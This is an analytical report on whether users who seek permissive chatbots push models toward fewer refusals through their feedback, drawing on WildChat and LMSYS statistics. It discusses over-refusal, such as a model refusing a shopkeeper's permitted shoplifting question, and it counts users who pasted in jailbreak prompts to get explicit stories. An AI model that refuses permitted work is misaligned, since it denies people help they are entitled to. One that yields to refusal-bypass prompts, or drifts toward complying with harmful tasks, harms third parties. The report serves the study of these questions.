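# Permissiveness-seeking chatbot users and feedback pressure against refusals

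## Who are permissiveness-seeking users, and how might they change a model?

A permissiveness-seeking user is someone who picks or stays with a chatbot largely because it complies with requests that others refuse. Companies train their chatbots to decline some requests, but they draw the line in different places, so a person refused by one chatbot can often get the same thing from another. Some companies also use their users' reactions to train the next version of a model, so people who choose a chatbot for its permissiveness could make later versions more compliant.

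Suppose a woman who writes romance for fun asks a chatbot for an explicit sex scene between two adult characters. The chatbot replies that it cannot write sexually explicit material and offers a version that ends before the sex begins. She pastes the same request into a second chatbot, which writes the scene. She gives that reply a thumbs-up, asks for the next chapter, and within a week does all her writing with the second chatbot.

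The woman is invented, but people like her exist. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) collected Reddit posts by people who describe romances with companion chatbots (products such as Replika and Character.AI that play a friend or partner). Some of the posts recommend rival services for their looser rules on erotic content. But her story doesn't show that any model changed. Her thumbs-up could change a model only if the developer used it in training and gave it some weight.

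### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A refusal here means a reply in which the model declines all or part of a request for policy or ethical reasons. A reply that declines because the model lacks the ability or knowledge ("I can't open that file") is a technical refusal. Developers usually teach the two in different training stages and from different data, according to *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026). A count that combines both kinds can fall because the model gained a skill, even if its rules haven't changed.

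Partial refusals are harder to count. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort replies into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. They judge each reply by what it delivers, because a model may announce a refusal and then comply anyway. The romance writer's first chatbot did the reverse by writing her a different story from the one she asked for. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company adopted "safe completion" as its refusal style in September 2025, meaning that the model gives whatever help the rules allow and withholds the rest. Under such a policy, flat refusals can become rarer even if the same things remain forbidden.

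During pretraining, a model learns to continue text drawn mostly from the internet, but it doesn't develop a settled habit of refusing requests. Developers build that habit in two further steps. In the first, instruction tuning, they train the model on many requests paired with good replies, so that it becomes more likely to give such replies. Some of the requests are harmful, and the good reply to those is a refusal.

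The next step, preference training, works on comparisons. The model produces two replies to the same request and a judge picks the better one. The judge may be a paid rater with written guidelines, another AI model, or an ordinary user. Nobody can judge every reply a chatbot will ever give, so developers commonly fit a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score r. In the usual form, the chance that a judge prefers reply A to reply B is

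P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two replies have equal scores, a judge is equally likely to prefer either one, and a reply that leads by one point has about a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Developers fit the scores to the judges' recorded choices, then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, usually with a penalty for moving far from its original behavior. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but its behavior still depends on the judges' choices.

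A reward model of this kind has no built-in rule about refusals. Refusing to give a bomb recipe scores well if raters with guidelines consistently choose the refusal, but if the judges are the people who wanted the recipe, the refusal may lose most of its comparisons, which would lower its score. How far this affects similar requests is hard to predict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that training can inadvertently teach behavior that conflicts with the company's rules, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations.

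Training can also make a model too strict. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the developer's own rules would allow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behavior, includes many examples. In one, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and the model replies that it can't help. OpenAI marks the reply as a violation. The examples used here come from the October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised.

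### What users leave behind

A chat log is a record of conversations between users and a deployed model. An entry typically contains the user's messages and the model's replies in order, the model's name and a date, and sometimes a pseudonymous identifier or a country. Researchers outside AI companies rely mainly on two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Logs often include flags on messages that an automatic classifier labeled sexual, hateful, violent or otherwise sensitive. A flag does not show that the message was harmful or broke anyone's rules, much less why the user chose that chatbot.

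A product's logs don't record what people do elsewhere, so when the romance writer leaves the first product, her log ends much as it would if she had finished her book.

Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgment, such as a thumbs-up or a vote between two replies. Implicit feedback is a judgment that the developer infers from behavior, such as praise in the next message, a retry, or an abandoned conversation. The writer gave explicit feedback with her thumbs-up and implicit feedback when she asked for another chapter and came back the next day. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret but comes only from users who choose to give it. Nearly everyone gives implicit feedback, but it is ambiguous. A user who rephrases a refused request may be annoyed, or may have noticed that the first wording was unclear. Both kinds of feedback record whether the user was pleased, even when the user was pleased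 to get help with a fraud.

### Four kinds of request

The word "permissive" runs together requests that have little in common except that some chatbots decline them.

The romance writer wants lawful adult fiction. She and her fictional characters are adults, and she is the only reader. Fewer refusals here can be called an improvement, because a refusal denies her the story and protects hardly anyone. But they may not be a correction of over-refusal, since the model may have been following its rules. OpenAI's 2025 rules told the model not to write erotica outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts, and their example of the right answer to a request for a "steamy story" left out explicit detail. A company with such rules would have to change them to let her have the scene. OpenAI wrote that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring one. Axios'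 *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped its plan for verified adults in March 2026. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the restrictions were still in place in September.

The argument for her does not extend to all sexual content. It excludes sexual material about minors, which OpenAI prohibits in every context, and sexual deepfakes of real people. It also does not apply to a fourteen-year-old who types the same request. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 that require the model to refuse sexualized role-play with them. A chatbot that cannot tell her from the teenager risks either refusing her or complying with the teenager.

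Whether a model should write offensive humor depends on whether the target has agreed to it. OpenAI's rules require the model to comply when a short, balding computer science professor asks to be roasted. But the model should decline if a user asks for new taunts to use on a gay schoolmate, who hasn't agreed to be mocked. A drop in the refusal rate for "insults" could therefore mean that the model is writing more roasts, helping with more bullying, or both.

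Borderline information is the most contested of the four. The same rules permit a general account of methamphetamine and its dangers but forbid quantities and temperatures. They let the model calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-meter radius, which takes only the standard formula for a sphere, but require it to refuse if the user says they need the answer to buy enough explosives. Refusing fewer borderline requests helps the many people who ask in good faith and also the few who do not. Whether that is justified depends on how detailed the answer is and how bad the worst use would be. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) treat the line between moderating too much and too little as company policy and a matter of public dispute, which seems right for borderline requests.

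This is much less true of help with plainly harmful tasks, such as forging a doctor's signature for an insurance claim or growing a dangerous pathogen from a tiny sample. Fewer refusals are a loss here because the harm falls on people outside the conversation, such as the doctor, who cannot rate the reply.

A reward model trained on raw ratings receives the same kind of data from a thumbs-down on a refused love scene as from a thumbs-down on a refused forgery. Whether feedback on love scenes changes how the model handles forgery requests is an empirical question, and the answer largely determines how much this feedback pressure matters for safety.

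### The hypothesis and its five links

The hypothesized loop has five steps. Permissive models attract permissiveness-seeking users, these users fill a large share of the logs, their feedback favors compliance, that feedback enters training, and the retrained model refuses less, which attracts more of them. Theorists have studied similar loops. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) models populations that divide themselves among services while each service adapts to the users it gets. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (2024) models users who choose strategically among services that retrain on observed usage. Neither model is about refusals, and in practice the loop may stall at any of the five steps.

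The first step is that lenient products attract users who want fewer refusals. Good evidence for this would be a surge of new users at a lenient product just after a rival tightened its rules, with price and quality unchanged, or users who say they switched because of refusals. A lenient product's popularity proves little by itself. Fortune (2025) cites the sexualized companion "Ani" in xAI's chatbot Grok in an article on demand for such chatbots, but people may use Grok for other reasons. This step fails if users care more about other things, or if they stay with a stricter product and work around its refusals. In The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots that finish a book*, a novelist gets graphic scenes from Grok and the story-writing service NovelAI but finds them "rushed and mechanical", so she keeps coaxing love scenes out of Anthropic's stricter Claude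 because its prose is better.

A large share of the logs can mean a large share of users, conversations or messages, and these may differ widely because one frequent role-player can produce more text than a hundred people who each ask a single question. To support the link, counts by person would have to show a sizable group returning repeatedly for things other chatbots decline. The link is weak if most flagged conversations come from a handful of accounts, or from ordinary users who ask once out of curiosity. However, even a small group may matter if nobody else gives feedback on the same kind of request. If 50 users in 1,000 ask for explicit stories and the other 950 never do, that 5 percent supplies all the feedback on how the model handles such stories.

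A clean test of whether these users reward compliance would randomly show people either a refusal or a compliant answer to the same request, then compare the ratings. The link between these users and pressure against refusals fails if they rate a well-explained refusal about as highly as compliance, or if they mark down compliant answers that are badly written. It also fails if everybody dislikes refusals equally. Feedback would then still push against refusals, but permissiveness-seeking users would not be the cause, and removing their votes would not remove the pressure.

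Whether feedback enters training is the hardest link for outsiders to check. The data and methods behind released models are mostly proprietary, as *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) points out, so the best evidence is a developer's own account of what it trained on. Some Character.AI users quoted in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) are fairly sure that the bots learn from other people's chats, but their belief is not evidence of how the bots are trained. A developer breaks the link if it discards flagged conversations or leaves sensitive requests to paid raters with guidelines. OpenAI also lists public feedback among the things that prompt it to revise its rules, so complaints about refusals can change a model through a staff decision, even if no user ratings are used to train a reward model. Such a deliberate change calls for a different response from accidental drift, even if users cannot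 tell the two apart.

The last link makes two claims, that the retrained model refuses less and that this draws in more of the same users. The strongest evidence for the first would be a comparison of two models trained alike except for the user feedback. Their compliance rates (the share of a fixed set of requests that each fulfills) would be compared separately for love scenes, insults, borderline questions and forgeries. A falling refusal rate in the logs is much weaker evidence. If the people whom a chatbot refuses go elsewhere, those who remain ask for fewer forbidden things, and the rate drops even though the model has not changed (a composition effect). Companies also loosen their rules for reasons other than user feedback. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI announced a turn toward "intellectual freedom" in February 2025, shortly after a change of US administration.

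The second claim holds only if new users arrive after the retraining. Without them, the model shifts once and stops. Even if the loop works, it wouldn't have to make every chatbot more permissive. The romance writer's complaints stopped when she left the strict product, so its next round of feedback may contain less pressure against refusals than the last.

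## How much of the public chat logs is sexual or otherwise borderline?

Permissiveness-seeking users can change a model through their feedback only if they supply a fair share of the conversations a developer could train on. In the two large public chat logs, sexual material makes up between 3 and 12 percent, depending on the classifier and on whether one counts messages or conversations. The share of users responsible for it is probably smaller.

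### How researchers gathered the two logs

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected conversations by offering free access to two chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. They hosted both on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree twice that the researchers could record and publish what they typed. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected 1,039,785 public conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. They scrambled the addresses before release, but others can still see which conversations came from the same connection.

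The users who took up the offer were not a representative sample of the public. Zhao and colleagues expect that most had some tie to IT because of where the chatbots were hosted. People also shared the link on Reddit, so the log may overrepresent members of the forums where it was posted. Anonymity may also have attracted users who wanted to say things they would avoid on a site that requires registration, which would inflate the share of permissiveness-seeking users.

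But a free chatbot with no login may also have suited people on low incomes or in countries where ChatGPT is banned, as Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) point out in *AI Fiction in the Wild*. About a quarter of the IP addresses came from Russia and China. The chatbot also used OpenAI's own models, so it was an odd choice for anyone who wanted only fewer refusals.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations from 210,479 IP addresses, collected from April to August 2023 on a different kind of site, which offered 25 models free and without registration. Visitors could talk to one model, put the same question to two anonymous models picked at random, or choose two models to compare. Nearly half of the conversations are with one open model, Vicuna-13B. Some of the 25 models had little safety training, which is relevant to whether permissive models attract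 these users.

The site kept people interested by publishing rankings of the models, and Zheng and colleagues think that most of its visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest releases. This makes a sexual or hateful prompt hard to interpret, because the same request may come from a romance writer who wants a story to read or from a hobbyist checking which models refuse. Gupta and colleagues also complain that a site built around judging models probably changes what people ask.

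### What the classifiers flagged

Zhao and colleagues ran WildChat through two automatic classifiers, OpenAI's moderation tool and the freely available Detoxify. Detoxify flagged 8.12 percent of user turns (single messages from the user), and OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05 percent. At least one tool flagged 10.46 percent, but both flagged only 3.73 percent. The researchers read some of the turns that only one tool had flagged and found that most did contain what it had detected. Each tool therefore seems to miss a good deal, and 10.46 percent is probably closer to the truth than 3.73 percent.

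Zhao and colleagues report that 88.51 percent of the user turns flagged by OpenAI's tool fell into its sexual category, which comes to about 5.4 percent of all user turns. A table in their appendix gives 5.93 percent instead, which would make nearly every flagged turn sexual. The discrepancy is too small to matter here.

For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues used only OpenAI's tool, and they counted a conversation as flagged if any message in it was, whether the user or the model wrote it. The tool flagged 54,427 of the million conversations (5.4 percent), including 33,968 for sexual content (3.4 percent of all conversations). Sexual content is again the largest category, though less dominant than in WildChat. The tool also flagged 21,167 conversations for harassment, 9,499 for violence, 3,591 for hate and 863 for self-harm, with many conversations in more than one category.

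These numbers cannot be compared directly with WildChat's because the units differ. Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running OpenAI's tool on 1,000 random examples from the LMSYS log. It flagged 3.08 percent of user turns, about half the rate in WildChat. The sample is small, but the gap is consistent with WildChat's anonymity and Reddit links attracting more people who wanted sexual stories.

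Zheng and colleagues also found many harmful messages that OpenAI's tool had missed. They built a test of 110 messages, mostly harmful ones that an older version of the tool had missed, and the newer version scored 0.36 out of 1. They chose hard messages, so the tool would score higher on ordinary ones, but they still expect the log to contain more harmful content than the tool flagged.

One of the missed messages asks for help with an erotic story about two female lovers, and another asks for a sexual scene involving a pupil and a teacher. The first looks like the romance writer's kind of request, while the second may well be something that OpenAI prohibits in every context. A correct classifier would have put both under "sexual", and the published totals do not separate the two kinds of request, so we can't tell from a figure such as 33,968 how many of those conversations a chatbot should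 have refused.

Zheng and colleagues also sorted the log by topic. They extracted the users' prompts from 100,000 randomly chosen English conversations, dropped very short and very long prompts, and used an algorithm to group the rest into 20 clusters of similar text. They then used GPT-4 to describe each cluster from the 100 prompts nearest its center. The researchers call three clusters unsafe. Hi-Network's *Nearly 10% of people ask AI chatbots for explicit content* (2023) lists their topics as erotic storytelling, sexual fantasies and role-play, and "toxic behavior across different identities". Sumability's *Study Finds 10% of Real-World Chatbot Conversations Focus on Erotic Topics* gives their shares as 5.71, 3.91 and 2.66 percent.

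The two sexual clusters add up to 9.6 percent of the prompts the algorithm sorted. The headlines reflect this figure, but one presents it as a share of people and the other as a share of conversations. The algorithm also assigns every prompt to a cluster, so each cluster probably contains some prompts that fit its description badly. Not all of the content is alarming either. In its article, Hi-Network compares some of the "unsafe" examples to erotic novels that ordinary bookstores sell.

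### Explicit fiction in WildChat

Moderation tools classify content, not what the user is trying to do. Gupta and colleagues came closer to measuring users' aims by labeling what they asked for. They started with the 573,453 English conversations in the first WildChat release and used a word list to screen out those unlikely to involve fiction. A language model was then given the first three exchanges of each remaining conversation and labeled whether the user asked for fiction, fan fiction or sexually explicit material. It labeled 195,271 conversations as fiction (34 percent of the total) and 57,724 as explicit (10 percent).

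The researchers checked these labels against 300 random conversations that all three of them had read. For explicit material, the model's precision was 0.84, meaning that 84 percent of the conversations it called explicit really were. Its recall was 0.69, so it found 69 percent of the explicit conversations and missed the rest. Correcting for both errors raises the estimate:

57,724 × 0.84 / 0.69 ≈ 70,300 conversations, or about 12 percent.

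This correction is rough because a random sample of 300 conversations would contain only three or four dozen explicit ones. The count could also miss conversations that turned sexual after the third exchange.

Of the 57,724 English WildChat conversations labeled explicit, 52,231 (about 90%) were also labeled fiction, which includes stories, scripts and role-play. The labels do not record how old the characters are or whether they are real people. Still, a chatbot that refused all of this explicit material would mostly be refusing fiction, and a good part of it may be lawful adult fiction.

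Other counts of the same log give very different shares for creative writing. Zhao and colleagues ran a classifier on a sample of 1,000 conversations and put 61.9 percent into a category that combines creative writing with general assistance. The Washington Post's 2024 analysis used a narrower category, creative writing and role-play. Its journalists sorted a random sample of 458 queries and put 21 percent in that category, 18 percent in homework help, 17 percent in search and other inquiries, 15 percent in work and 7 percent in coding (Willison 2024). With a sample of that size, the 21 percent could easily be off by four points either way.

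Vice's *People Mostly Use AI for Homework Help and Erotic Fiction* covered the same analysis, which drew on nearly 200,000 English conversations. Despite the headline, the article's figure of around 20 percent is for creative writing of every kind, including fan fiction, poems and scripts. Neither that figure nor Gupta and colleagues' 34 percent is an estimate of erotica.

### Turns, conversations and people

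Suppose the romance writer is one of 100 people who use a small chatbot site in a given week. The other 99 each ask one question. She holds 25 conversations and sends 20 messages in each, all for her novel. She is 1 percent of the users but accounts for 25 of the 124 conversations (20 percent) and 500 of the 599 messages (83 percent). A journalist could correctly report any of these three percentages as the share of the site's use that is erotic.

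The published figures count different things in the same way:

| Log | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | User turns that at least one classifier flagged | 10.46% |
| WildChat | User turns that both classifiers flagged | 3.73% |
| WildChat | User turns that OpenAI's tool flagged as sexual | 5.4–5.9% |
| WildChat, English only | Conversations labeled explicit | 10% (about 12% after correction) |
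| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversations with any flagged message | 5.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversations with a message flagged as sexual | 3.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English sample | Prompts in the two sexual clusters | 9.6% |

The flagged share can be higher or lower when counted by conversation instead of by message. One flagged message flags the whole conversation, so the conversation share is higher when flagged messages are spread thinly over many conversations. This seems to happen in WildChat, where 17 percent of English conversations were flagged by at least one classifier, compared with 10.46 percent of user turns in all languages. If the flagged messages are concentrated in a few very long role-plays, as the romance writer's are, the conversation share is lower than the message share.

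The hypothesis is about people, but none of the rows counts them. Gupta and colleagues provide the best evidence on people, although only for fiction. They estimated which IP addresses belonged to the same person by matching similar prompts from the same state or region, which gave 10,082 fiction users. The most active 2 percent, about 200 people, produced over 156,000 fiction conversations, or nearly 800 each. This was more than 80 percent of all fiction conversations. More than half of the fiction users had only one fiction conversation in the log.

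When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, fiction fell from 34 percent of English WildChat to 7.1 percent. They do not report the same calculation for explicit content. Scaling its 10 percent share down in proportion would give about 2 percent, but this assumes, without good reason, that erotica is as concentrated among heavy users as fiction in general. The share could be lower if a few devoted role-players write most of the erotica, or higher if many visitors try it once.

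Even the 7.1 percent understates the share of people who ever ask for fiction, because it comes from a sample of one conversation per user. Someone with 50 conversations, five of them stories, will usually be counted as having asked about something else. The sample is still useful for judging what a typical visitor wants, because it counts every user equally.

Address matching could count a person who used the chatbot at home and in a library as two users if the prompts differed enough. It could also count two strangers in the same state as one user if they pasted in the same prompt, and Gupta and colleagues warn that their method is prone to this second error. Some of the heaviest "users" might therefore be several people, though only a great many such errors would undo a concentration this strong.

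Heavy users are not necessarily seeking a permissive chatbot. One person in the log held more than 900 conversations over eleven months, and the examples Gupta and colleagues print are time-travel stories, fake news articles and plots featuring the actor Matthew Broderick. Few chatbots would decline to write these. Among users with at least two fiction conversations, near-duplicates made up 69 percent of the prompts sent by the heaviest 2 percent, compared with 42 percent for the average user. If a developer trained on raw logs, a few hundred people's favorite plots would appear thousands of times, whether or not the plots were sexual.

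Some WildChat users' motives are easier to infer because they pasted in prompts, copied from the internet, that are meant to stop a model from refusing. Zhao and colleagues counted uses of the seven most prominent prompts. The most common, which asks for explicit stories, was used 3,903 times by 211 users, an average of about 18 times each. The next was used 2,337 times by 531 users. All seven account for 9,845 uses, which would be just under 1 percent of WildChat's conversations if each use began a new one.

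These users presumably pasted in such a prompt because they had met refusals or expected them. The 211 make up about 0.1% of the IP addresses in the log. The true number of people trying to get around refusals must be higher, since many would write their own prompts or use one outside the top seven. Still, the pattern matches what Gupta and colleagues found for fiction, where a small group kept coming back. It also shows that some people worked around a stricter model's refusals, at least for a time, when they could have looked for a more permissive model.

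### Edgy humor and dangerous requests

Neither log has a label for humor. A classifier may label a request for an offensive joke as harassment or hate, or not flag it at all. Zheng and colleagues' definition of harassment covers harassing language "towards any target", so it has no exception for a target who has agreed to be mocked. A professor's request for a roast, a teenager's request for taunts to use on a gay schoolmate, and a user's insults to the chatbot would all fall in the same category.

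The flags can at most suggest how common edgy humor might be. In WildChat, the appendix table puts harassment at 0.70 percent and hate at 0.14 percent, according to OpenAI's tool. Detoxify puts insults at 2.80 percent. In the LMSYS log, 2.1 percent of conversations carry a harassment flag and 0.4 percent a hate flag. These figures are poor estimates of edgy humor because they include abuse that nobody meant as a joke and miss jokes that are cruel in meaning but mild in wording.

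The LMSYS categories also overlap. Harassment flags appear on 21,167 conversations, but only 20,459 flagged conversations lack a sexual flag, so at least 700 have both flags. Some of these could be insults within a sexual role-play. The cluster about toxic behavior and identities (2.66 percent of prompts) may contain some jokes about ethnic or religious groups, but its description fits sincere questions about prejudice equally well. A usable estimate would require people to read a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations and record whether the user wanted a joke, who the target was and whether the target had agreed.

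The logs are even less informative about requests for borderline information or help with plainly harmful tasks. Both groups of researchers report five categories from OpenAI's tool: sexual content, harassment, hate, violence and self-harm. Requests to forge a doctor's signature or explain how methamphetamine is made fit none of them. The low totals for violence are therefore weak evidence of how often people ask for dangerous help, and much of the violence they include is probably fiction. Almost everything these logs can establish about permissive use concerns sexual content, where the case for refusing is often weakest.

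### Would a mainstream chatbot's logs look the same?

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release of the log, with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a product that the general public uses. They followed 11,905 people who used Copilot between April and September 2024, sampling about 250 people for each number of active days from one to 49, and another group with 50 or more. A language model assigned every conversation to one of 30 subjects.

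WildChat's mix of subjects looked unusual compared with Copilot's. Creative writing made up 21.6 percent of conversations among WildChat's least active users and 3.5 percent among Copilot's. On a measure of distance where identical mixes score 0, WildChat scored 0.28 against Copilot's least active users and 0.19 against its most active. WildChat's mix is therefore closer to that of heavy users, and Hicke and Tomlinson advise against treating it as representative of the average person.

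Hicke and Tomlinson's list of subjects includes one called "adult", for conversations about finding, consuming or producing pornography. It accounts for 0.6 percent of conversations among Copilot's least active users and 0.2 to 0.3 percent among the more active groups, far below the 10 percent that Gupta and colleagues found in WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson's figure for WildChat's least active users is only 0.4 percent, lower than for Copilot's, so most of the gap must come from how the two studies counted rather than from WildChat being free and anonymous.

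Several differences in method point that way. Each conversation gets only one subject, so an erotic story may be counted as creative writing. The researchers also removed IP addresses with more than 161 conversations to avoid treating a shared network as one person, and that rule would also remove the kind of heavy user who dominates Gupta and colleagues' count. The conversations they kept and removed total about 3.2 million, well short of the 4.8 million in the log's name. If the missing conversations are mostly flagged ones, the study could not have found much adult material in WildChat with any method. The 0.6 percent for Copilot is better read as a minimum for explicit requests on a mainstream product than as an estimate, because the 3.5 percent counted as creative writing could include erotic fiction.

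The 30 subjects also don't show how much of the logs is edgy humor. Joking with the chatbot counts as small talk, but a joke about a politician would go under politics. Small talk makes up 2.4 percent of conversations among the least active users of both products.

OpenAI has published *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), and Anthropic has studied millions of conversations with Claude. Gupta and colleagues object that recent reports by the two companies do not mention erotic or pornographic content, even though journalists have written at length about people's AI boyfriends and girlfriends. They suspect that the companies may have put such conversations in broad categories like content creation, and they add that the companies have little financial motive to be open about it.

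The objection is a fair reason not to assume there are no explicit requests when a company doesn't report any, but it doesn't show that companies are hiding a large number. A chatbot that reliably refuses erotica will lose some of the people who want it, so its logs may contain few such requests. Company researchers also sometimes report on the subject. Hicke did the Copilot study as an intern at Microsoft, where Tomlinson works, and the paper gives the adult share in a table. To answer Gupta and colleagues, a report would need to give the share of explicit requests by message, by conversation and by user, and how many of them the model refused.

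Hicke and Tomlinson also asked whether people change as they get used to a chatbot. They divided each person's active days into four equal periods and compared the first with the last. Habits barely changed. Copilot users' messages became 6 to 10 percent more complex, and their topics shifted little. Over the same months, Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much, because people who joined later behaved differently from earlier users. For example, requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1 to 11.6 percent of tasks.

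This is the composition effect in a mainstream product. If sexual requests follow the same pattern, they probably become more common in a log because new users arrive already wanting them, not because existing users drift toward erotica. The study is only indirect evidence for this, since it reports averages, which could hide some people moving toward a subject while others moved away. It also did not test what happens when a chatbot begins to allow something it used to refuse. A person who had always wanted explicit stories might appear to have stable habits for months only because the chatbot kept refusing to write them.

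## Do permissive models attract these users?

Sexual conversations make up a far larger share of use on some permissive models than on strict ones, but this doesn't prove that permissiveness attracted users. The best evidence suggests that people prefer a permissive model for requests a stricter one would refuse. The evidence that lenient rules bring a product new users is much weaker. Almost all of it concerns sexual content, so little can be concluded from it about requests for borderline information or help with plainly harmful tasks.

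Three changes can raise the share of users who ask for sexual content, and a researcher who sees only the final share cannot tell which one occurred. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, and 50 of them (5 percent) ask for explicit stories. If 50 more such users arrive from stricter products, the share rises to 100 in 1,050, or 9.5 percent. If nobody arrives but 450 of the other users leave, it rises to 50 in 550, or 9.1 percent. If nobody arrives or leaves, but 50 of the other users discover that the chatbot will write explicit stories and start asking for them, it rises to 100 in 1,000, or 10 percent.

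Only the arrivals count as attraction under the hypothesis. When other users leave, the same 50 people cast a larger share of the votes, even though the chatbot hasn't drawn in anyone new. When ordinary users experiment, the extra feedback comes from people who might never have left a stricter product over a refusal. To tell these three cases apart, researchers would have to follow individual users and record when they joined, what they first asked for and when they left.

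### Seven models on one site

The LMSYS log allows a comparison of models that were all free on the same website. For seven of its 25 models, Zheng and colleagues counted the conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at least one user message. The fourth column below shows that count as a share of all the model's conversations. The last column, a rough measure of permissiveness, shows the number of conversations with a flagged reply for every 100 with a flagged user message.

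| Model | All conversations | With a flagged user message | Share | Flagged replies per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 22.8% | 95 |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 5.0% | 30 |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 4.9% | 69 |
| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 78 | 3.5% | 23 |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 3.2% | 85 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 2.8% | 6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 2.3% | 54 |

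Vicuna-33B looks like a strong example of a permissive model attracting these users. It was the most permissive of the seven models, and its share of flagged conversations was more than four times any other model's. It accounted for 3 percent of the conversations in the log but at least 18 percent of those with a sexual flag. Of its conversations with a flagged reply, 93 percent had a reply flagged as sexual.

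The other six models don't fit the pattern. Vicuna-13B is the second most permissive model but ranks fifth by share of flagged conversations, below the much stricter GPT-4 and Claude-2. Without Vicuna-33B, a model's permissiveness is almost unrelated to its share of flagged conversations.

One reason may be that Vicuna was the site's default model, so many of Vicuna-13B's half a million conversations probably came from people who never chose it. Their ordinary questions would make any group that did choose it harder to detect. In absolute numbers, Vicuna-13B had more than twice as many flagged conversations as Vicuna-33B. Some of GPT-4's 368 flagged conversations, by contrast, could have come from hobbyists testing whether they could get past its safeguards, in which case its strictness attracted them.

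Automated use could also distort the figures. Zheng and colleagues found two topic clusters full of near-identical prompts that someone may have submitted by script, and they did not remove duplicates before counting flagged conversations. One person with a script could have produced much of Vicuna-33B's excess. The public release has no user identifiers, so nobody outside the project can check how many people produced those 7,083 conversations.

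The models were also not all available at the same time. Meta released Llama-2 in July 2023, three months after the collection began, so its users may have differed from those who tried Vicuna-13B in April. The published dataset doesn't date individual conversations, so the models can't be compared within the same week. The counts also include the site's anonymous battles, in which users can't seek out a permissive model.

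Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, kept only English conversations in which users talked to a single model. He looked only at the first message, which he called risky if OpenAI's tool scored it above 0.01. This threshold is very low, and one prompt that exceeded it asked for a gangster's speech, "a little more violent". By this measure, 34.2 percent of Vicuna-33B's conversations opened with a risky message, compared with 10.2 percent for Vicuna-13B and 10.1 percent for GPT-4.

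Users write the first message before the model has replied, so Vicuna-33B's high share can't be explained by users who began with an innocent question and grew bolder as the model complied. However, some users may have learned in an earlier conversation that Vicuna-33B would comply, and the figure does not separate them from new arrivals.

Kireyev's other figures again suggest that refusals explain only part of the pattern. Llama-2-13B-chat refused 68 percent of risky first messages and Vicuna-13B refused 24 percent, yet such messages opened about 10 percent of the conversations with each. The original Llama-13B, which had no training as a chatbot, also refused 24 percent, but risky messages opened 19.9 percent of its conversations. Something other than the refusal rate must explain why that share was about twice Vicuna-13B's. Two possible explanations are Vicuna-13B's status as the default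 model and the kind of hobbyist who would try a model without chatbot training.

### Changes in WildChat's models

A comparison over time avoids some of these problems, because the website stays the same while the model changes. WildChat offers a rough natural experiment. Zhao and colleagues found that in April and May 2023, the chatbot's replies were flagged at a higher rate than users' messages. After June, the rate for replies fell sharply, to below the rate for users' messages. They attribute the drop mainly to OpenAI's June 27 model update.

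The rate for replies started above the rate for users' messages and ended below it, so the users' rate must have fallen by less, if it fell at all. This counts against the idea that most people sending these messages were ordinary visitors who asked only because the model complied, since those visitors should have given up soon after the update.

Thousands of people kept sending risky requests to GPT-3.5 after an update made it stricter, and some persisted even after a refusal. Kireyev's sample for the updated model contains 29,936 English conversations, from 10,130 IP addresses, that opened with a risky message between June 2023 and February 2024. He selected these conversations for their risky openings, so the sample can't be used to tell whether such requests became rarer.

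The experiment is rough because the GPT-4 chatbot went offline at almost the same time. Zhao and colleagues suspended it for lack of money, and it had no traffic from July to October 2023. If its users had asked for more or less sexual content than GPT-3.5's, their departure would have changed the overall rate even without the update. A better test would use the log's scrambled IP addresses to compare individual GPT-3.5 users' requests before and after June 27. If the same people asked for less sexual content, that would support the third explanation. If the people who had asked for the most stopped using the chatbot, the change would be a composition effect.

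Later WildChat data suggest that a few persistent users can raise the share with no influx at all. Kireyev drew samples of ordinary English traffic for three OpenAI models that the site offered in 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Period | IP addresses in sample | Conversations from repeat addresses | Conversations with a risky opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Aug–Oct 2024 | 9,260 | 44% | 39% |
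| GPT-4o-mini | Aug 2024–Apr 2025 | 6,813 | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Apr–Jul 2025 | 2,231 | 83% | 82% |

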